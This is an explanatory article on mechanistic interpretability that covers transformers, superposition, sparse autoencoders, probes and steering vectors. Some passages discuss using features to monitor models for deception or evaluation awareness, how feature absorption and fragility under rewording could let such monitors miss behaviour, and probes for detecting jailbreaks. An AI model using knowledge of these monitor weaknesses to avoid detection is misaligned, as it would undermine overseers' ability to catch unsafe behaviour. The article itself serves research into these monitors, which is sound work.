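# What mechanistic interpretability can and cannot explain about large language models

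## What it means to explain a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its computation depends on its weights, which are billions or, in some models, trillions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps until the predictions become good. Engineers don't choose these numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why the model gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that looks for such reasons in the network's internal computation, rather than studying only the text it produces.

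Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020 in the Circuits thread, a series of articles by researchers at OpenAI on networks that classify images. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that Olah wanted to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification and which were meeting growing scepticism at the time. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic gave the first explicit definition in 2021, comparing the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. That meant reverse engineering the whole network, a goal that leading laboratories have since retreated from. Researchers now use the term more loosely, often for any inspection of a model's internals.

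### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the methods in this field depend on how a transformer works. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each of the five words here is one token. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that one such model, Gaperon, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the residual stream for each token.

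Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads, and each head multiplies the stream by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value for every token. The head compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of the corresponding value the head copies to the query's position. At the word "is", some head's query might strongly match the key for "France", so the head would add information about France to the stream at the end of the prompt. Since attention only reaches backwards, only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from there.

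The feed-forward part, also called an MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return to the original length. The original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. A neuron computes one weighted sum of the stream, applies the non-linear function, and adds one fixed vector back into the stream in proportion to the result.

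Both parts add their output to what is already there. If $h_0$ is the starting vector at some position and the model has $L$ layers, the final vector is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell\right).$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this sum as central because it lets researchers split the computation into contributions from single components. The split carries through to the output, where a last matrix turns the final vector at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If "Paris" scores 2 points higher than "Lyon", it is about 7.4 times as probable ($e^2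 \approx 7.4$). The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

All the numbers that the model produces along the way are its activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

A person with all the weights and a calculator could go through these steps by hand and arrive at "Paris". They could have found that answer by running the model, and they would still not know why the model gives it.

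*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers who study language models are in a strange position for a science. They can measure every quantity in the network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any part at will, yet they do not understand the system. On the paper's account, a good explanation uses regularities to give a shorter description that helps somebody understand. A zip file is shorter than the original but explains nothing, because it doesn't help anyone understand the contents. A complete list of a network's weights isn't a good explanation either, because it doesn't shorten the description.

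One difficulty is that many of the numbers have no meaning individually. Suppose someone rotates every vector that enters the residual stream and applies the opposite rotation wherever a component reads from it. All 4,096 numbers at each position would change, but the output would stay the same. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses an argument of this kind to show that we have no reason to expect a single coordinate of the stream to stand for anything.

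Redundancy makes language models even harder to explain. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers have found models in which many separate groups of components do exactly the same thing. They have also switched off one part of a model and seen other parts take over its function. Even a correct account of one component may therefore give little idea of what the model would do without it.

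### Neurons, features and superposition

Neurons are more promising to study than the coordinates of the stream. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the vector of neuron values would change the result, and training has some tendency to align neurons with useful properties of the text. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that appear unrelated. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces this observation to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, who found neurons that stood for "strange mixtures of ideas".

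Researchers mostly explain language models in terms of features. A feature is a pattern in activations that stands for one concept or property, such as "this text is in French". In most work the pattern is a direction, and the activation vector extends further along it when the feature is more strongly present. Researchers measure the feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that direction. The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage and colleagues considered several and preferred to call a feature any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition they admitted was slightly circular.

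The superposition hypothesis would explain why neurons are polysemantic. It holds that a model stores more features than it has neurons, or more generally than it has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. In a small example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) represent three features, here called French, dog and law, as arrows of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

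If only French is active, at strength 1, the activation vector is the French arrow. Reading all three features gives 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative readings to zero, as ReLU does, leaves 1, 0 and 0, so two numbers have stored three features without error. If two features are active, both at strength 1, their arrows interfere, and each feature reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1.

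| Active at strength 1 | Readings (French, dog, law) | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dog | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

French and dog each come out at only half their true strength. In principle, a decoder that assumed at most two active features could recover the right values. When all three features are active, the arrows cancel and the vector is the same as when none are active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

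Whether storing an extra feature helps the model depends on how often features occur together. If each is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, so the extra feature rarely interferes with the others. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Spaces with more dimensions can hold far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

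The triangle also shows how superposition affects neurons. If each axis is a neuron and the French arrow lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal neuron responds to all three features and the vertical one to both dog and law, so neither has a single meaning. But neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, each on its own neuron. If both arrows are turned by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features still don't overlap. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition, and researchers still dispute whether large language models rely on it.

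### Circuits and interventions

Features describe what is present at one point in the network. A circuit is a set of connected components that is said to carry out a particular task. The best-known example involves induction heads. Given the sequence A B A B A, a model can predict B because one part of the circuit matches the current A with an earlier A, and another part copies the token that followed the earlier A.

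To find out whether a proposed circuit does the work, researchers intervene: they deliberately change some activations and watch the output. They can set a component to zero (ablation), add a feature's direction to the stream (steering), or copy activations from one run into another (activation patching). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a standard way to score a patch. For the example above, one would run the model on "The capital of France is" and again on "The capital of Italy is", and choose a measure $m$, here the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". One then repeats the Italy run with some activations copied in from the France run and computes

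$$\rho = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Italy}}}{m_{\text{France}} - m_{\text{Italy}}}.$$

A value near 1 means that the patch restored the preference for "Paris", and a value near 0 means that it did almost nothing. Copying the stream at the country's position before the first layer must give exactly 1, because the prompts differ only there. Copying it at the same position after the last layer gives 0, because the prediction is read from the end of the prompt. Attention moves the information between these two points, and patching one layer at a time shows at which layers this happens.

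Interventions also have limits. A patch can succeed at a site that is only one of several routes to the answer, and an ablation can do no damage because later components compensate. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that an intervention may prove a component matters without revealing what it does. Several accounts of the component's function can predict the same drop in performance, and to choose between them a researcher needs an experiment for which they predict different results.

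### Three meanings of "explain"

Researchers who report that they have explained something about a model may have done any of several things, and succeeding at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Some results show what the model represents. For example, a researcher might show that the activations at the end of the prompt encode that the country is France. This does not show whether the model uses that information. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require, and others in which how easily a property could be read from the activations did not match how much it affected the output.

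Other work shows how the model computed an output, by tracing the steps from the prompt to "Paris" and testing them with interventions. This is a much stronger claim, and the explanations are often partial. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that induction heads account for only one step of the computation. A full explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises that the sequence repeats, and how attending to the earlier tokens leads it to output the repeated token.

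The remaining goal is to predict a model's behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. Zhao stresses that a mechanistic explanation always concerns one behaviour on one set of examples, so knowing how a model copies a name in one type of prompt does not reveal why it refuses a dangerous request. People can also predict behaviour without knowing the mechanism. A regular user of a chatbot, for example, can often guess which requests it will refuse. For anyone worried about how a model will act in circumstances its developers never tested, prediction is the kind of explanation that matters, and it is easy to mistake a discovery of the first kind, such as a feature for deception, for the ability to predict what the model will do.

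### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition that matches the middle meaning, showing how an output came about. They count an explanation as mechanistic if it meets four conditions.

- It is *model-level*: it concerns the neural network, and leaves aside the surrounding software that picks tokens, runs tools or links several models together.
- It is *ontic*: the things it refers to really exist in the network. A useful fiction that happens to give good predictions does not qualify.
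- It is *causal-mechanistic*: it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "Prompts about France usually get French answers" is only a correlation, and "the model is trying to be accurate" only cites a purpose.
- It is *falsifiable*: some possible experiment could show that it is wrong.

The definition matters most for judging faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the model's computation. An explanation can reproduce all of a model's outputs and still describe the wrong steps, just as two programs can sort the same list by different methods and return identical results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs *behavioural faithfulness*, and reserve *explanatory faithfulness* for explanations whose intermediate steps match the model's.

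This is only a proposal. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. The proposal also sets a high standard. Saphra and Wiegreffe remark that a similar requirement, a complete causal path from input to output, would exclude most of the field's early work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge a drawback of the model-level condition. People deal with whole systems, which may search, call tools or consist of many cooperating models, and an account of the network alone may explain little about how such a system behaves.

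Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that no explanation is best for every purpose. A rough account can be enough for nudging a model's tone, but guaranteeing its safety requires a far more precise one. Mechanistic interpretability also assumes that humans can understand the concepts a model uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and offer it as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. If people can never understand many of the important concepts, the project will fail however good its tools become.

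## Breaking activations into features with sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, a model's features are overlapping directions in its activations, and nobody knows in advance which directions they are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to find them. It relies on the assumption that a model may have a great many features but only a few are active at any one token. Researchers therefore look for a large set of directions such that just a few add up to any given activation vector, and hope that the model uses the same ones.

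### How an SAE works

The researcher first picks one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, then runs a large amount of text through the model and records the activation vector at every token. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) did this for three models with text from the web. Their longest training runs used 500 million tokens, and it is standard to use hundreds of millions.

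The SAE encodes each activation vector $a$ as a much longer list of numbers $f$, then decodes $f$ to get an approximation of $a$. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, write the two steps as

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU or a variant of it. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, $a$ has 2,304 entries, and Ghosh and colleagues gave $f$ either 16,384 or 65,536. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that a feature reads from, and the bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ sets how strong the reading must be before the feature fires. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activation.

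Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise, on average over all the recorded activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the feature activations, so training favours reconstructions that use few features and activate them weakly. The number $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. Without the penalty, an SAE could use thousands of features for every token, and there would be little reason for any of them to have its own meaning.

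Doubling a decoder column and halving the feature's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that feature's penalty. To prevent the penalty from being lowered this way, the standard recipe fixes the length of every decoder column at 1, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

Many newer SAEs drop the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries of $f$ and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate firing threshold for each feature. The largest SAE in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) is a TopK SAE for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. It has 131,072 features, of which 32 can fire at a time.

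Suppose an SAE has learned the three arrows in the triangle of French, dog and law exactly, and uses them as both encoder rows and decoder columns. When only French is active, the SAE reconstructs the French arrow exactly. When French and dog are both active, the encoder outputs each at half strength, so the SAE picks the right features but its reconstruction is half as long as it should be.

### How features get their labels

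Training an SAE produces thousands of numbered but unnamed features. To name one, researchers collect passages that activate it strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. They then test the description by having a language model use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose labelled all 32,768 features in each of two SAEs this way, testing each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, with a quarter of the labels below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. The public website Neuronpedia hosts such labels for many open SAEs.

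A high label score doesn't show that an SAE has captured what the model computes. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on randomly chosen activations with SAEs trained on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The SAEs trained on the more varied activations got better label scores in 79% of comparisons, but their reconstructions were worse. Ladner and Althoff cite an experiment in which SAEs trained on randomly initialised models got label scores similar to those for trained models.

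### SAEs in large models

Early enthusiasm for SAEs rested on the hope, described by Elhage and colleagues in 2022, of finding a way to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". This might eventually let researchers check a claim such as that a model will never lie. In 2024, OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Anthropic trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, scaling the method up to commercial models. Anthropic's report, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, is best remembered for a feature that fires for the Golden Gate Bridge. It made a good case that SAEs could find recognisable concepts in a model people were using. But Chanin and colleagues point out that the report was one of several studies that found that features often matched poorly with simple independent tests for the same concept.

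Anthropic still uses SAEs on its own models, though for a more modest purpose. *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how the company's researchers look for features that were active in transcripts where a model behaved worryingly. Some of these features represent general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being evaluated, and the researchers can then use them to monitor other transcripts. The work is laborious because a reply of 1,000 tokens with, say, 50 active features per token gives 50,000 feature activations to look through, and many of them concern syntax or particular words.

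Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one of their examples, a model says that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about arithmetic and digits, while the strongest feature of the averaged one was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse for picking out the right turn from ten, with 74% success against 95%, because ordinary features often contain the exact words of the text. These results are preliminary and come from a 7-billion-parameter model, but they suggest that some of the practical trouble with SAEs comes from describing every token separately.

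### What the reconstruction leaves out

SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on the first eight layers of two small models. The reconstructions explained 77% to 83% of the variance in the activations of Qwen2 0.5B, and 74% to 89% in Llama 3.2 1B. The features therefore failed to capture between 11% and 26% of the variance.

When researchers insert an SAE into a running model, they often add back the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct, called the "error term", so that the SAE doesn't change the model's output. This makes experiments cleaner, but the error term has no label, and if the model relies on something in it, a list of active features won't show that. A bigger SAE may not fix this, because an SAE can only add up directions, and Chanin and colleagues cite work by Engels and others which found that part of the error does not decompose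 linearly.

### Splitting and absorption

Even when an SAE reconstructs activations well, its features may not be the ones a person would expect. When researchers train a wider SAE on the same activations, separate features for algebra and geometry might replace a single feature for mathematics, which is called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found an example in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of open SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. One SAE had separate features for words starting with a lowercase L and words starting with a capital L, instead of one feature for both.

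Splitting is fairly harmless, since both halves are easy to recognise and combine. But it makes a model's features hard to count, because the number depends on the width of the SAE. Bussmann and colleagues also broke features down further by training a second SAE on the decoder columns of a first one. It divided a feature for Einstein into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

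Absorption is more serious. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of words and looked for features that tracked the answer. One feature, 6510 in a layer-3 SAE, seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often a feature is right when it fires with the share of true cases it detects, was 0.81 out of 1. But the feature did not fire on the word "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe (a simple classifier trained to read one property from activations) correctly detected the S.

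A different feature, number 1085, fired instead. It responds to variants of the word "short", and its direction contains a small "starts with S" component. This component was about a fifth as large as in the main "starts with S" feature, but 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the stream. Setting 1085 to zero hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other feature did. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of its direction, removing 1085 no longer had a significant effect, which shows that the "short" feature had absorbed the general one.

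The training objective encourages this. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". Whenever the model reads the word "short", both properties are present, so the activation is $s + t$. An SAE can represent this activation in two ways.

| | Active features | Reconstruction | L1 penalty (before multiplying by λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $s$ at strength 1, $t$ at strength 1 | $s + t$ | 1 + 1 = 2 |
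| Merged | $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$ at strength $\sqrt{2}$ | $s + t$ | $\sqrt{2}$ ≈ 1.41 |

The merged direction also has length 1, so it obeys the usual constraint, and the reconstruction is equally perfect. All the SAE needs is a way to keep the general feature silent on "short". It can do so by reading from the direction $s - t$, which gives 1 for an ordinary S-word and $(s - t)\cdot(s + t) = 0$ for "short". Training therefore favours the merged version, even though the general feature now has an exception that nobody would guess from its label. (The proof by Chanin and colleagues doesn't rescale the merged direction to length 1, so there the penalty falls from 2 to 1.)

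The argument also held on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only in the presence of another. Some absorption remained even when the narrower feature occurred by itself 5% of the time, and the general feature fired at only 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. TopK SAEs have the same problem without any L1 penalty, because merging two features frees a slot that the SAE can use to reduce error elsewhere.

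Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language model SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main feature doesn't fire at all and one other feature clearly takes its place. This is a concern for safety work because a feature that fires on every deceptive passage a researcher has looked at could still fail to fire on a particular kind of deception that has a narrower feature of its own.

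### Different runs, different features

If SAEs uncovered the features a model really has, two SAEs trained in the same way should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, with identical data in an identical order. Only the random starting weights differed. They then paired up the features of the two SAEs so as to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall, doing this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

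By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs on Pythia increased the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were junk, but others had good labels. One, with a label score of 0.865, fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was unrelated to law. So failing to find a feature for a concept in one SAE is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that concept.

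SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features in common. Agreement increased with longer training and fell when features were added. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat the result as a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

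Ghosh and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects this by training SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and comparing each with one trained on 500 million, using the same strict matching rule. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, which apply the limit on active features across a whole batch of activations, the share of matching features rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. Reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE after only 5 million tokens, so a researcher who watched only the reconstruction error would have stopped training long before the features stabilized.

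The disagreement has a more optimistic reading. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a 2026 reply to Paulo and Belrose by Gerasimov and others found that the unstable features contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur from run to run. On that view, two SAEs might find the same plane, for example, but use different axes within it. This would support the claim that SAEs find real structure in the model, but it helps less with interpretation, because researchers label the individual axes.

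### Whether features survive a change of wording

A safety auditor who uses SAE features to decide which requests to block needs features that stay much the same when someone rephrases a request without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff tested this on five small open-weight models, using sentences from Wikipedia. In each sentence they picked a target word with many dictionary senses and altered only the words before it, because attention doesn't let later words affect the target. They replaced one or all of the content words with synonyms, or had a language model rephrase the sentence.

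They compared the 20 strongest features before and after by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. A score of 1 means the lists contain the same features. The table shows the results for SAEs at the layer with the lowest overlap in each case.

| Model | One synonym | All content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
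| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means only eight or nine of the 20 features remained, and 0.62 means about 15. Transcoders, which approximate a feed-forward layer, also lost many of their top features.

However, these numbers come from a search over possible activations, not from the reworded sentences themselves. For each original sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations that all the rewordings produced at the target word and found the smallest box containing them, with a range for each coordinate. They then searched the box for the point that changed the top features most. Such a point can combine extreme coordinate values from different rewordings, so there may be no sentence that produces it. Real synonym swaps would probably change the top features less than the table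 suggests. The search could also have missed points in the box that change them more.

Their main illustration has the same limitation. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the top eight features for the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online" were biological, including one for mould growth and one for molecular biology. The permitted swaps include changing "someone" to "somebody". A search of the resulting box, aimed at these four features, removed all of them from the top eight, so an auditor reading the new list would see nothing about biology. This shows that the SAE is fragile near the original activations, but not that typing "somebody" would fool the auditor.

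The model may also respond differently to the new wording, and a faithful SAE should then show different features. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the single-synonym rewordings, so some of the lost overlap may accurately reflect the model's sensitivity to wording.

To separate the two explanations, Ladner and Althoff used formal verification software to calculate a guaranteed limit on how far any coordinate of the SAE's reconstruction could be from the true value, anywhere in the box. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the limit was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that the rewordings caused in the residual stream. In later layers it grew so large that they doubt the features can still be interpreted meaningfully. The errors they found by searching also grew, so the looseness of the limit can't explain the growth.

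They also tried to fix the problem by retraining GPT-2's layer-6 SAE with a loss that penalises the errors possible anywhere in the box, instead of only those at the original activations. The guaranteed limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features on an unaltered sentence dropped from 74 to 14, while ordinary reconstruction got slightly worse. Yet they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive every change within the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2's fragility, which is plausible, but they haven't ruled out that the SAE is still partly responsible. Their guarantees also apply to one layer at a time and don't cover concepts for which the SAE has no feature.

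Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, which were checked by hand. Common features nearly always stayed active. Rare ones, active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, often didn't, and this got worse as $k$, the number of features the SAE allowed to fire at once, increased. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the rate at which rare features stayed active from 64.5% to 49.7%, whereas quadrupling the width of the SAE made almost no difference. In the widest SAEs, the same increase in $k$ cut the mean squared reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89, so tuning $k$ for accuracy would make the rare features less reliable.

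The cutoff explains why features disappear when a text is paraphrased. With $k = 128$, the 128th and 129th features often have almost the same score, and a slight change in the activations can swap them. Features just above the cutoff disappeared in 94% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Some of these losses may be legitimate, since a rare feature can stand for a particular word that the paraphrase removed. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations over each text before applying the SAE. Researchers normally use these features on single tokens, where the rates might differ.

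They then added a term to the training loss that pushes features active on the original above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. In GPT-2, the survival rate of rare features on held-out texts rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The benefit depended heavily on the model. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, where 93% of rare features already survived, the rate rose by 1.7 points, and in Gemma 2 9B it fell from 64.7% to 63.9%.

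## Probes and steering vectors, and whether features do better

An SAE finds thousands of directions that researchers must then interpret. But researchers often already have a property in mind, such as the harmfulness of a request, and can collect examples with and without it. Linear probes and steering vectors, which are older and much simpler tools, each use such examples to find a single direction. If SAE features are close to the concepts a model uses, they should at least compete with these tools.

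### Reading a property with a probe

To train a probe for harmful requests, a researcher runs labelled requests through the model and records the activation vector $a$ at one layer, often at the last token. The probe turns each vector into a probability that the request is harmful:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot a + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts only the direction $w$ and the number $b$, leaving the language model's own weights alone. It minimises the average of

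$$-\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

where $y$ is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, so confident mistakes cost the most. If a new request gives $w\cdot a + b = 2$, the probe puts the probability of harm at about 0.88. Researchers often score probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

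A probe's high score on new examples shows that the information is present at that layer and can be recovered with a weighted sum of activations. It doesn't show how the model computed the property or whether later layers use it. The probe may also have learned something else that correlates with the labels, such as punctuation.

### Changing behaviour with a steering vector

The usual way to compute a steering vector is to average the activations over examples that have the property (the set $P$), average them over examples that don't (the set $N$), and subtract:

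$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{a\in P} a \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{a\in N} a, \qquad a' = a + \alpha v.$$

While the model runs, the researcher replaces $a$ with $a'$. A positive $\alpha$ adds the property and a negative one subtracts it. If $\alpha$ is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense.

One could also steer with a probe's direction $w$, but the best direction for detecting a property can be a bad one for adding it. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, which share random noise $n$. Examples without the property are at $(n, n)$ and examples with it are at $(1+n, n)$. A probe can separate them perfectly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$, which is what the property adds. Steering with the probe's direction would also lower the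 second coordinate, which the property doesn't affect.

Steering is an intervention, so unlike a probe, it can show that a direction affects behaviour. It doesn't show whether the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample from Makelov and others. A simplified version has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the prompt is about France and −1 when it is about Italy, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 on all ordinary prompts, though a positive value would make the model answer "Paris".

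Now suppose a researcher searches for a direction along which copying activations from the France run into the Italy run changes the answer, and finds $(1, 1)$. The copy turns the Italy activation $(-1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$, and the model answers "Paris", but only through a pathway that it never normally uses.

### Detecting a known property

Researchers expected SAEs to help most where labelled examples are scarce or misleading. A probe restricted to a few features, each representing one concept, should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

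Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained each SAE probe, a linear probe, on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B, including an ordinary linear probe. They measured whether a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data would get better test results with SAE probes among the options.

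With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having SAE probes as an option slightly lowered average performance. The option also did not improve average performance when training data was scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data, validation scores were no longer a reliable way to choose a probe, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe. The SAE probe did worse on average in both situations.

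One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French test sentences because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still read only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to read, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a pattern in which promising SAE results kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

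Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar experience when it tried to detect harmful requests in the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the work in March 2025. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) that were absent from training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as those asking the model to rewrite a harmful request in capital letters.

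An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the unfamiliar data, and no single SAE feature matched it. Probes on five or more features were close to perfect on familiar data but transferred less well to the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the gap came from information missing from the SAE's reconstruction, since an ordinary probe did slightly worse on the reconstruction than on the original activations.

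Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that this was not a good test of SAEs, because even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly into human concepts might not give probes that generalise better. An ordinary probe can already combine all the same information, so the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. The DeepMind researchers came to share some of this doubt, but they still thought the size of the gap counted against SAEs. That seems fair, since people hoped SAEs would improve tools like monitors for harmful requests.

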